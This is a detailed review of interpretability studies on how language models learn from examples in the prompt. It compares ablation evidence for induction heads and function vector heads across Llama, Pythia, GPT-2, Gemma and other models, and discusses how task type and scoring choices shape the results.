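Removing an induction head also removes any other function it has, so the drop in accuracy might come from losing that function instead. To address this, Crosbie and Shutova used attention knockout, which blocks a head from attending to chosen positions but leaves the rest of the head working.

They first looked at where five of Llama's strongest induction heads attended on the word tasks. In one prompt, the highest-scoring head, in layer 15, attended from the final colon mostly to labels, and especially to the correct one. From the end of the word "grape", it attended to words that had followed earlier fruits. The pattern at the final colon was clearest in later layers and did not appear in every head. The knockout then tested whether this pattern matters:

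1. Take the same top 1% or 3% of heads as before.
2. For each position in the prompt, find the earlier tokens that came right after a token of the same category. For the final colon, these are the labels that followed earlier colons. For a fruit, they are the animals that followed earlier fruits.
3. Stop the chosen heads from attending to those tokens, and leave their attention to all other positions open.
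4. Run the model and measure accuracy.

In the letter tasks the letters do not belong to categories, so step 2 covered only labels, colons and line breaks.

The third step uses the same device that prevents a transformer from looking ahead at later tokens. A head turns its raw match scores $s_{i,j}$ into attention weights $a_{i,j}$ with the softmax function:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j} + M_{i,j})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{i,k} + M_{i,k})}$$

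Here $i$ is the current position, $j$ is the position it attends to, and $M_{i,j}$ is normally 0. Setting $M_{i,j}$ to $-\infty$ makes the weight exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that the total is still one. As an invented example, suppose a head at the final colon gives 0.6 of its attention to labels, 0.3 to the marker at the start of the text and 0.1 to everything else. After the knockout, the labels get 0, the marker gets 0.75 and the rest gets 0.25.

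In Llama, blocking the pattern did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. With 1% of heads affected, accuracy on the ten-shot repetition task fell to 65.3% after blocking and 59.7% after removal. On the recursion task, it fell to 68.7% and 67.9%. Across the three letter tasks, blocking caused 82% to 97% of the loss that removal caused. This strengthens the case considerably, because it means that these heads contribute to the answer mainly by attending to the positions that an induction head would attend to. The match was poorer for ten-shot word pairs with 3% of heads affected, where accuracy was 82.2% after blocking and 69.4% after removal, so the heads must have contributed something besides this pattern on that task.

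With 3% of heads affected, InternLM2 scored 61.2% on the ten-shot repetition task after the knockout, against 72.5% when the same heads were removed by mean ablation. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that the heads depend on their usual attention pattern to work. Another possible reason is that the two interventions replace a head's normal output with different things. Mean ablation substitutes an average, which is probably harmless. After the knockout, a head attends to other targets instead and may write misleading information, so the loss may partly reflect new errors.

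The experiment also had no control that blocked the same positions in randomly chosen heads. Because the knockout stopped the final colon from attending to any of the earlier labels, it would disrupt any head that gets its information from the labels, including an FV head. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about which positions matter than about which type of head does.

### Later studies of Llama and Qwen

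*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* repeated the pattern tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to Crosbie and Shutova's smaller model. The researchers built larger datasets and changed the word tasks so that only the Foo class had a consistent pattern, while the Bar class mixed four kinds of pairs. They used zero ablation and measured recall, the share of examples in each class that the model labels correctly. They counted the model's next token as its answer, whatever it was, so an ablated model could score below 50%.

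With ten examples, removing the top 3% of heads (31 heads) lowered recall on sequences with a pattern by 75 to 77 points in the letter tasks and by 53 and 63 points in the word tasks. Removing random heads lowered it by at most five points. In the text, the researchers attribute the drop to removing "three or more heads", but the losses they cite match their tables' results for removing 3% of heads, which is 31 heads.

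Removing the top 1% of heads, about ten, barely changed recall on sequences with a pattern, but recall on random sequences (labelled Bar) in the repetition task fell by 44 points. Since the two classes were the same size, overall accuracy fell by about 23 points, not far from the 32 points that Crosbie and Shutova had found. Removing 3% reversed the bias. The model missed most of the patterns, but its recall on random sequences rose by 15 points. In both cases, the model had become much worse at telling the classes apart. Some of its outputs were broken as more heads were removed, so part of the collapse may reflect general damage, but a model that produced only nonsense would not have improved on the random sequences.

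The same study also examined repetition neurons, which are units in the multilayer perceptrons that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. Switching off 250 of them in the last fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's layers lowered recall on patterns by 38 to 68 points. Switching off both the neurons and the top 3% of heads lowered it by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. The researchers proposed that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate these neurons. However, if the heads worked only through the neurons, switching off the neurons as well should have lowered recall only slightly further. The larger combined loss suggests that each also contributes independently.

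*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (April 2026) used a task much closer to what induction heads are known to do. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters in random order. The model saw earlier lists followed by exact copies and had to copy the last list. The researchers measured how often the model, after producing one letter, produced the next letter in the list. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this probability was 0.98 in the intact model, 0.90 with 50 random heads removed, and 0.28 with 50 induction heads removed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing 50 induction heads reduced it from 0.97 to zero, and removing random heads did not reduce it.

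Those are the clearest comparisons in a noisy set of results. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads (0.46 against 0.54). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing 100 random heads reduced the probability to zero, while removing 100 induction heads left it at 0.25. The random heads came from outside the top 300 by induction score but were not matched by layer. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were also tested but did not learn the task reliably enough to include.

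A second experiment in the same study makes general damage a less likely explanation. Each prompt contained 500 common words in random order, followed by one of those words again, with no solved examples. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the word that had followed it the first time a probability of 4.3% with one induction head removed, 1.4% with 100 induction heads removed, and 6.9% with 100 random heads removed. Removing random heads raised this probability in seven of the eight models, so the decline was specific to induction heads. However, copying a list is a few-shot task in which the whole answer is already in the prompt, so the result provides little evidence about tasks such as naming the capital of Kenya.

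### Whether these heads are the only mechanism

Crosbie and Shutova called induction heads "a fundamental mechanism underlying" few-shot learning, but they did not argue that these heads fully account for it. They acknowledged that ablation cannot establish this, because disabling one part of a model does not show what the other parts do. They expected that researchers might find further mechanisms. They also noted that they had tested the knockout only on the letter and word patterns. Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, and they were unsure how this affects the formation of induction heads.

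The limitation matters because learning from examples may take several steps. One set of heads might find the relevant labels, and another might combine them into a representation of the task. Removing either set would then lower accuracy to chance, so an experiment that removed only the first would show that the first is necessary but not whether the second is too. Yin and Steinhardt raise the more direct objection that some heads with high prefix-matching scores are also FV heads. Crosbie and Shutova compared induction heads only with random ones, so their experiments don't show whether removing FV heads would have lowered accuracy more.

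## The view that few-shot accuracy depends on function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with FV heads in a paper they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. They removed equal numbers of each kind from the same models, tested them on the same tasks, and found that removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest FV heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

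### The same models and tasks for both kinds of head

The twelve models were Llama 2 7B, the four sizes of GPT-2, and seven sizes of Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit group EleutherAI trained for research. They range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because the researchers ablated a percentage of each model's heads, the number removed varied greatly from model to model:

| Models | Heads in total | 2% of heads | 20% of heads |
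|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 1 | 10 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 26 |
| GPT-2, Pythia 160M | 144 | 3 | 29 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 8 | 77 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 14 | 144 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 205 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 24 | 240 |

Yin and Steinhardt chose FV heads by their effect on few-shot prompts, so testing those heads on the same tasks would have favoured them unfairly. They therefore split 37 tasks from the original function vector paper at random, using 26 to compute FV scores and keeping 11 for testing. (Another passage in their paper gives the number of scoring tasks as 37, but the account of the ablations gives this split.) They then added eight new tasks, for a total of 19 test tasks. Four were variations on the older tasks, such as translating from French to English, and four were binding tasks, in which a model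 has to keep track of which property belongs to which person or thing.

The split makes the test fairer because the FV heads are tested on new tasks, but many of these tasks still resemble the scoring tasks. For example, the models had to translate English into German in the test, and into French and Spanish in the scoring tasks. They also had to name a musician's instrument in the test, and an athlete's sport in the scoring tasks.

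Each task had 100 test prompts, each containing ten solved examples and a new query. The accuracy on a single task therefore has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The average over all 19 tasks is much more reliable, with a standard error of about one point.

The researchers used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over their collection of tasks. Using the average over prompts for a single task would have put back the information that the ablation was supposed to remove, because function vectors consist of those single-task averages. They report that the findings also held for zero ablation and for replacing a head's output with another head's.

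### Removing the top heads by each score

In the simpler of their two experiments, Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads by FV score and by prefix-matching score, and removed the top 1% to 20% of heads in each ranking. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. They did not yet account for heads that rank high on both scores.

Removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference was greater in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. The latter result agrees with Crosbie and Shutova, who also removed the top induction heads without sparing any FV heads among them. Taken alone, these results suggest that both kinds of head contribute to few-shot accuracy and that FV heads contribute more.

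As more heads were ablated, the damage from removing induction heads approached the damage from removing FV heads. One possible reason is that the two sets share more heads as they grow. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, the top 20% of each would have a fifth of their heads in common on average. In Pythia 6.9B, however, the two sets shared less than 30% of their heads even at the largest ablation. The overlap can explain the convergence only if the shared heads matter much more than the rest.

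### Removing one kind and sparing the other

To find out, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 5% of the heads means removing 51. The procedure for induction heads was then as follows:

1. Rank all 1,024 heads by prefix-matching score.
2. Go down the list, but skip any head that is among the 20 with the highest FV scores.
3. Stop after choosing 51 heads, and ablate them.

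For FV heads they did the reverse, going down the FV ranking and skipping any head in the top 2% of induction heads. They replaced each skipped head with the next one on the list, so the number of heads ablated stayed the same.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly reduced it. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that most of the harm from removing induction heads in the simpler experiment had come from removing heads that were also FV heads. They wrote that a model that keeps its top 2% of FV heads can still learn from examples with reasonable accuracy.

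These results appear only in graphs, so the sizes of the losses are approximate. The intact Pythia 6.9B answered about half of the test questions correctly. With FV heads removed and the top induction heads spared, its accuracy fell to about 20% at the lowest point.

This is the best evidence for the view, for two reasons. First, the researchers removed up to 205 induction heads from Pythia 6.9B, while Crosbie and Shutova removed only 10 or 31 from Llama-3-8B, which has the same number of heads. Even at that scale, sparing just 20 heads meant that the removal did about as much harm as removing random heads. Second, both ablations removed the same number of heads, so that number cannot explain why one did so much more harm than the other.

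The comparison with random heads may hide some of the effect of removing induction heads, though. If the random heads came from the whole model, a 20% sample would include about four of the 20 strongest FV heads, whereas the induction ablation with exclusion includes none. The control would then do some harm that the induction ablation could not, so removing induction heads could have an effect and still look no worse than random removal. This bias is small when only 1% or 2% of the heads are removed, and it grows with the size of the ablation.

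Results from Llama 2 7B, the only Llama model in the study, suggest that the top induction heads also matter to some extent. The intact model's accuracy was about 60%. Without exclusion, the most harmful ablation reduced it to about 20% or less. With exclusion, which spared about 20 heads of the other kind, accuracy stayed above 30% throughout. The spared heads may have helped because they also acted as FV heads, or because induction itself was useful.

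### Results on individual tasks

The average over 19 tasks combines some that a model does almost perfectly with others that it can hardly do. In Yin and Steinhardt's task-by-task graphs, the intact Pythia 6.9B scored at least 95% on two tasks, picking the first of five listed words and capitalising a word's first letter. It scored below 20% on a task about capitalising a word's second letter and on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five answer options would give 20%. Ablation cannot show which heads a model uses for a task it cannot do, so the average mostly reflects the tasks on which the model did well.

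The problem is worse in small models. The smallest GPT-2 answered none of the English-to-German questions correctly, whether or not heads were ablated, and stayed below 4% on French to English. Pythia 70M averaged only about 10% to 15% over all 19 tasks before ablation. Ablating FV heads and ablating induction heads had similar effects in that model, but its low initial accuracy left little room for a large difference.

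On the tasks that the larger models can do, the study has an advantage over the work on OPT-66B, where most tasks were multiple-choice tests that the model did nearly as well without examples. In this study, the model usually has to produce the answer itself, and without examples it often cannot tell what is wanted. If the prompt is only a country's name, the right answer could be its capital, its currency or its French translation. GPT-J answered few such questions correctly when Todd and colleagues tested it zero-shot. Most of a model's few-shot accuracy on these tasks comes from the examples, so a large loss after ablation means the model has lost much of what it learned from the prompt.

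The paper classifies only three of its 19 test tasks as extractive, meaning that the answer can be copied from the prompt. These tasks are picking the first of five words, picking the animal or the object from a list of three, and finding an organisation's name in a sentence. The test tasks do not include the letter patterns on which Crosbie and Shutova found their largest losses. The average therefore mostly reflects abstractive tasks, where simple copying is of little use.

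### Why earlier studies had pointed to induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt gave three reasons why earlier work had reached a different conclusion. The most important, in their view, was that it had measured in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues had used the token-loss difference, which in most of the twelve models depended more on induction heads than on FV heads, whereas few-shot accuracy depended more on FV heads. The other reasons were that earlier ablations had not controlled for the overlap between the two kinds of head, and that some earlier studies had used small models.

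Together these explanations account well for the difference from Olsson and colleagues, who used another measure and ablated heads only in small models, but much less well for the difference from Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy directly. Model size does not explain the latter difference either, because their models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, are both larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. If FV heads become more important as models grow, those two models should have depended less on induction heads.

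Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the heads they removed were also FV heads, so some of the loss may have come from removing FV heads. The number was probably small, since at most about 15% of the top induction heads in the twelve models were also top FV heads. If Llama-3-8B is similar, the ten heads whose removal badly hurt performance on the repetition task would have included one or two top FV heads.

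One or two overlapping heads might be enough to cause the loss. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by the same kind of score and found that most had an effect close to zero, while a few had much larger ones. But no one has shown that such heads caused the loss in Llama-3-8B. Repeating the letter-pattern experiment with the top FV heads left intact would test this directly. If accuracy no longer dropped sharply, the overlap would explain the earlier result; otherwise, the cause would most likely be the difference between the tasks.

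Yin and Steinhardt also tried to explain why in-context learning improves when induction heads form. Many FV heads in Pythia had high prefix-matching scores early in training and lost them as their FV scores rose. This led them to conjecture that induction helps a model develop FV heads, which then take over. If so, induction heads could be important during training but play only a small role in the finished model. The researchers did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming, and they acknowledged that it does not explain the FV heads that never had high prefix-matching scores.

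### Adding what the heads write

In the original function vector paper, Todd and colleagues added the attention heads' outputs to a model but did not ablate any heads. This tests whether the outputs are enough to make the model do a task, not whether the model needs them.

Their results on prompts with shuffled labels were even stronger than those on prompts without examples. Adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8%, and Llama 2 70B's from 52.3% to 96.5%. These figures again count only questions that the model can answer given ten correct examples. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vector was 80.4% for GPT-J and 93.0% for Llama 2 70B. But on prompts without examples, the vector had little effect in GPT-J on four tasks, including finding synonyms and judging sentiment.

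Yin and Steinhardt ran a similar experiment on their twelve models. They summed the average outputs of the top 2% of FV heads for each of 40 tasks and added the result to prompts with shuffled labels. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads. The function vector restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B. They suggested that this model's unusually small heads might be the cause, but had only preliminary evidence.

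The two kinds of experiment support each other. Adding the output of FV heads can restore most of the accuracy lost to a bad prompt, and ablating the heads in a model with a good prompt removes much of its accuracy. None of the studies of induction heads described so far shows a comparable recovery on tasks such as country to capital. But the two sets of heads overlap somewhat even in the original work. Three of GPT-J's top ten FV heads also had high prefix-matching scores, so Todd and colleagues concluded that induction heads play some part in forming function vectors.

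### Later support and its limits

Several later studies also found that FV heads matter. *Causality ≠ Invariance* inserted head outputs from open-ended questions into multiple-choice prompts. The same FV heads had the largest effects, so their importance does not depend on a single prompt format. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that FV heads are causally important for abstractive tasks, and the ablations in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* support the same conclusion.

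None of this shows that few-shot accuracy depends on FV heads alone. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (ICLR 2026), Yang, Cho and Inoue point out that ablation studies measure how much a component affects learning from examples but not how. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives an example of why this matters. In Llama models, removing FV heads greatly reduced accuracy on translating lists of words, and so did removing concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning instead of the word itself.

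Transferring the output of FV heads from one translation prompt to another changed the language of the answer, while transferring the output of concept induction heads changed its meaning. A correct translation needs both the right word and the right language, so removing either set of heads makes the answer wrong. Someone who removed only the FV heads could conclude that translation depends on them, but would miss that it also depends on the concept induction heads.

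*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) found a similar division of labour in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to continue patterns in which the third item repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The researchers built a function vector for each rule, multiplied it by 25, and added it to prompts without examples. They then repeated this with other heads ablated at the last position:

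| Condition | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No function vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, 7 symbolic induction heads ablated | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, 9 readout heads ablated | 13% | 29% |

Symbolic induction heads work out the abstract pattern, and readout heads use the result to fetch the answer. The vector could largely replace the output of the symbolic induction heads, which fits the idea that it specifies which rule to apply. But it helped little when the readout heads were missing. Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so the improvement was not a side effect of disturbing the model.

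FV heads may also depend on earlier heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* ablated previous-token heads, which supply the information that induction heads use to find a match. In a model with ordinary training, removing two of them brought accuracy close to zero. One possible reason is that the model must connect each answer in the prompt with the preceding question so that FV heads can combine the results. If so, part of the induction circuit is necessary for few-shot learning even where induction heads are not. However, previous-token heads may also have other uses. In models whose training discouraged copying, removing them reduced accuracy more gradually.

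Finally, the FV ranking can miss heads that are essential to a particular task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a task in which the answer to every sum is one too high, so that 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. With 16 examples, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. After six heads were ablated, it never did, and gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time.

None of the six heads was among the FV heads found with Todd and colleagues' method. Yet they had much the same function, each writing part of the "add one" instruction at the equals sign. This fits poorly with a strict version of the view, in which a fixed set of top-ranked heads is responsible for every task. It fits better with a looser version, in which models learn from examples by building a representation of the task, and the heads that build it vary with the task. An FV score averaged over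 many tasks favours heads that help with most of them, so a head that is indispensable for only one can rank low.

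## The view that it depends on what the task requires from the prompt

Crosbie and Shutova found their largest losses on letter patterns and arbitrary labels, while Yin and Steinhardt mostly tested tasks such as translating words. A third view attributes their differing results to this difference in tasks. It holds that induction heads matter when the model can learn the rule or labels only from the prompt, and matter little when the examples merely indicate a task the model already knows. Much of the evidence comes from studies with other aims, such as finding out why models repeat mistakes from their prompts.

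### One task with two sets of labels

Suppose that a model has to sort objects into sports, plants and animals:

```
hockey is sport
onion is plant
horse is animal
tennis is
```

A second version replaces the categories with symbols:

```
hockey is #@
onion is @%
horse is !&
tennis is
```

In the first version, the model has learned from training that tennis is a sport. It needs the examples only to determine that the answer should be a category and not, say, "popular". In the second version, nothing in the model's training connects tennis with `#@`. The model has to match tennis to hockey, which is similar, and then find the symbol that followed hockey. This is the looser form of induction that Olsson and colleagues had conjectured.

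The contrast between familiar and new tasks cuts across the one between extractive tasks, whose answer the model can copy from the prompt, and abstractive tasks, whose answer it has to produce itself. Either type can follow a familiar rule or a new one:

| | Familiar from training | Learned only from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the prompt | Labelling reviews Positive or Negative | Labelling reviews Foo or Bar |
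| Answer does not appear in the prompt | Naming a country's capital | Giving an answer one too high for every sum |

The view predicts that removing induction heads will do much more harm in the right-hand column than in the left. The top left cell is not clear-cut, because a model can copy the word "Positive" from an earlier example or produce it unaided, and some researchers class such tasks as abstractive.

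### Removing 50 induction heads

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, compared ordinary and symbolised prompts in eight models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B, Falcon2 11B, OLMo 7B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score, using 100 sequences of 25 random tokens repeated once. They then set the attention weights of the top 50 heads (about 5% of the heads in a model with 1,024) to zero, which stopped them passing on any information. As a control, they removed 50 heads drawn at random from the whole model, and repeated the draw five times.

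In one task, the model had to sort objects into three categories, as above, with 20 examples in each prompt. In another, it had to complete a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to", where the right continuation is Matthew. The symbolised version replaced the two names with symbols. This task contains no solved examples, so it tests whether a model can keep track of arbitrary symbols rather than whether it can learn from examples.

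On both tasks, accuracy on ordinary prompts was "very robust" to the removal of induction heads. Accuracy on symbolised prompts fell significantly, and by much more than when random heads were removed. Song and colleagues suggested that models answer ordinary prompts from memorised facts, but need both those facts and their induction heads when the prompt contains unfamiliar symbols. They presented each model's accuracies as graphs. Each task had 100 prompts, so a single accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

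The scoring may explain part of the robustness. According to the main text, the model's answer was whichever of the three categories (sport, plant or animal) had the highest probability, so guessing would be right one time in three. An appendix describes a stricter rule, under which the model has to produce the whole answer, but that does not fit the stated chance level. When the choice is limited to three categories, a model that has learned nothing from the examples can still choose sport for tennis. The test therefore cannot show whether the damaged model would still answer with a category if it could give any answer.

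A third experiment used school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each prompt contained ten problems with worked solutions, and the model had to write out its own steps before answering. In the symbolised version, symbols replaced the names of people and objects, and the numbers were random. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Heads removed | Ordinary, intact | Ordinary, induction heads removed | Ordinary, random heads removed | Symbols, intact | Symbols, induction heads removed | Symbols, random heads removed |
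|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 11 | 1 | 7 | 29 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 150 | 59 | 21 | 52 | 87 | 51 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 250 | 59 | 1 | 50 | 87 | 10 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 150 | 89 | 86 | 89 | 96 | 61 | 98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 250 | 89 | 51 | 87 | 96 | 51 | 94 |

With 150 induction heads removed, Llama 3 70B lost 3 points on ordinary problems and 35 on symbolised ones, as the view predicts. Llama 2 70B did not fit the prediction, losing 38 points on ordinary problems and 36 on symbolised ones. With 250 heads removed, it could solve almost no ordinary problems. The two sets of problems also differ in difficulty, because the researchers built the symbolised set from 12 problems that Llama 2 7B could already solve. This is why the intact models did better on the symbolised set.

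Song and colleagues suggested that the losses on ordinary problems occur because a model has to copy its intermediate results into later steps. It also has to copy the numbers in the question, such as how many trees Jerry cut down, because training doesn't supply them. If this is right, a broader form of the view holds, in which induction heads matter whenever the answer depends on details that only the prompt contains. But the losses on maths problems would then be weak evidence about learning from examples, because the details the model needs are mostly in the question and its own working.

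### Examples with wrong labels

A model can also learn a false rule from its prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification examples with consistently wrong labels. A prompt about film reviews, for example, would mark every positive review Negative and every negative one Positive. GPT-J's accuracy across 14 datasets averaged 65.5% with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly gave the particular wrong label that the examples suggested, so it was following the false rule and not just making more random errors.

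To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for attention to labels that followed inputs of the same class as the new one. If $A(x, y_i)$ is the attention that a head pays from the new input $x$ to the label $y_i$ of the $i$-th example, and there are $L$ possible labels, the head's score is

$$\sum_{\text{same class}} A(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} A(x, y_i)$$

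In a hypothetical example with three labels, a head that gives 0.5 of its attention to labels of the same class and a total of 0.2 to labels of the other two classes scores 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. Halawi and colleagues also called this a prefix-matching score, but they measured it on a toy classification task, so a head could rank high on it and still rank low on prefix matching measured with random tokens.

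Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with incorrect examples. Unlike random heads, the five heads also raised the false label's score well above the true label's, so the researchers named them false induction heads.

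Accuracy on correct examples fell by only about one point on average, though it rose by about six points on SST-2 and fell by six on ETHOS. The overall pattern still resembles the one Song and colleagues found. The model can do without these heads when the examples agree with what it learned in pretraining, because that knowledge leads to the same answer. The heads help make the model follow the prompt when the examples contradict that knowledge.

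A further test on SST-2 supports this reading. Halawi and colleagues decoded the answer GPT-J would have given if its computation had stopped at an earlier layer. When the examples had reversed labels, the answers decoded from earlier layers matched the true label more often than chance, but not when the labels were A and B instead of Positive and Negative. Without meaningful labels, the model apparently had no answer from training to use.

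More than 60% of the gap remained after the ablation. Halawi and colleagues thought they might have missed some of the components involved, or that replacing the outputs with zeros might have disrupted the model in other ways. On the toy task, removing up to 75 heads further improved accuracy when the examples were wrong.

### A new rule for addition

Removing such heads might protect a model from bad examples, but it could also stop the model from learning useful rules. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* found that closely analogous heads make such learning possible. In its study of off-by-one addition, Gemma 2 9B needed six particular heads to follow the new rule. When the researchers tested the intact models, they never included the right answer among the examples, so the models could not succeed by copying it.

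The six heads belong to a circuit that resembles the induction circuit but passes on an operation instead of a token:

1. Early in the computation, the model works out the ordinary sum, so at "1 + 1 =" it expects 2.
2. At the 3 that actually follows, previous-token heads attend back to the equals sign. The researchers propose that they register the difference between the expected answer and the given one.
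3. At the last equals sign in the prompt, the six heads attend to the answers in the earlier examples and pick up this difference.
4. They write "add one" into the residual stream, and the model changes its own answer from 6 to 7.

The researchers ablated the six heads by replacing their outputs with their outputs on a prompt containing ordinary sums. They repeated the ablation on four other tasks: adding two to every sum, shifting the answer to a multiple-choice question by one letter, shifting letters of the alphabet by two places as in a simple cipher, and adding in base 8. Accuracy fell substantially on all four, and the model tended to give the ordinary answer instead. It kept some of its ability to follow the new rule on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other heads must contribute to those two.

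The learned rule can be limited, as the base-8 results show. On 200 sums in which the base-8 answer differs from the ordinary one, the intact model made the right correction in only 30, and the model without the six heads made none. Removing these heads would make a model harder to mislead with false sums, but also unable to adopt an unusual convention that a user wanted.

Off-by-one addition fits the third view well, because the model can already add and only the prompt shows that it should add one more. It is weaker evidence about induction heads as the other studies define them, because the researchers found the six heads by their effect on this task, not by their prefix-matching scores. They named them function induction heads because the circuit is similar to that of induction heads.

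### Recognising the task and learning the mapping

Yang and colleagues divided learning from examples into task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means working out which answers are possible, for instance that the reply should be Positive or Negative. Task learning means working out which of those answers belongs to the new input. They looked for heads that specialise in each.

Both of their scores use the unembedding vectors of the labels. A token's unembedding vector is what the model multiplies with its final state to get that token's score. Let $a$ be a head's output at the last position, $u_y$ the unembedding vector of label $y$, $y^*$ the right label, and $P$ the projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors. The two scores are

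$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y \neq y^*}\; a^{\top}(u_{y^*} - u_y)}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

The recognition score measures how much of a head's output concerns the labels, whether right or wrong. The learning score measures how far that part favours the right label over the wrong ones. Suppose two labels have perpendicular vectors of length 1. A head that adds 3 to the score of each label has a recognition score of about 4.2 and a learning score of 0. A head that adds 1 to the right label and subtracts 1 from the wrong one scores about 1.4 on both.

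Yang and colleagues tested six models, including Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt. They measured accuracy and how often the model answered with any of the labels in the prompt, right or wrong. The intact Llama-3-8B did so nearly 100% of the time.

- Removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads cut it to about 20%, so accuracy collapsed as well.
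- Removing the top 3% of task-learning heads lowered it by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The model still gave one of the labels, but often the wrong one.
- Removing the top induction heads had much the same effect as removing task-recognition heads. Accuracy fell mainly because the model stopped answering with the labels.

The rankings agree with the ablations. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for task recognition but only at about the middle for task learning, where random heads would rank. Yang and colleagues concluded that induction heads mainly help the model recognise the set of labels.

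This is evidence against the third view for two reasons. The datasets used ordinary labels, so if the view were right, removing induction heads should have done little harm. And if these heads matter most when the model has to learn an arbitrary mapping, they should resemble the task-learning heads rather than the task-recognition heads.

Much of the first conflict comes from how the studies score answers. Yang and colleagues allowed the model to answer with any token in its vocabulary, while Crosbie and Shutova considered only the labels and took the more likely one. An ablated model whose top answer for a film review is "great" fails the first test, but it can pass the second if it gives Positive a higher probability than Negative. When any token is allowed, even a familiar task requires the model to get the exact label words from the prompt.

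The second conflict is harder to resolve in favour of Yang and colleagues. If induction heads only helped the model recognise the labels, removing them would not lower accuracy when the model has to choose between two given labels. Yet in that setting, removing them from Llama-3-8B, the same model, lowered its accuracy on SST-2 by 23 points when the labels were Foo and Bar. At least some of its induction heads must therefore help to link each label to its class, even if the average induction head does not.

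Yang and colleagues also scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left nothing to learn except the labels. Removing task-learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing task-recognition heads was still very damaging. When they instead replaced the labels Negative and Positive with 0 and 1, removing task-recognition heads had little effect. They attribute this to the change in the set of labels, which meant that the heads' original function no longer applied. The experiment does not settle how much induction heads matter for arbitrary labels, because a head that promotes the words Positive and Negative does not necessarily copy whatever label it finds.

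They also added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples. On classification, adding the output of task-recognition heads raised accuracy to the few-shot level, while adding that of task-learning heads helped less. When the task was to write short film reviews with a given sentiment, which has no fixed set of answers, the output of task-learning heads improved the ratings most. How much each type of head helps therefore depends on the task, much as the third view holds, although that view would predict a different division between heads.

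### Models trained with little reason to copy

Another way to test what induction heads are needed for is to train a model that has few of them. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025, revised 2026) did this with a training method called HAPAX, comparing two models with 1 billion parameters trained on the same text, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX. Because the experiment changes how a model develops and ablates nothing in a finished model, it can show whether few-shot learning can arise without strong induction heads, but not whether an ordinary model relies on the ones it has.

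A language model is normally trained to predict every token. HAPAX omits the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If "vintage cars" occurs twice, the second "cars" does not count, because an induction head could have predicted it. This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens. As a control, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps, omitting the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. At that point, the ordinary model completed 93.7% of repeated random sequences correctly, the control model 93.5%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%.

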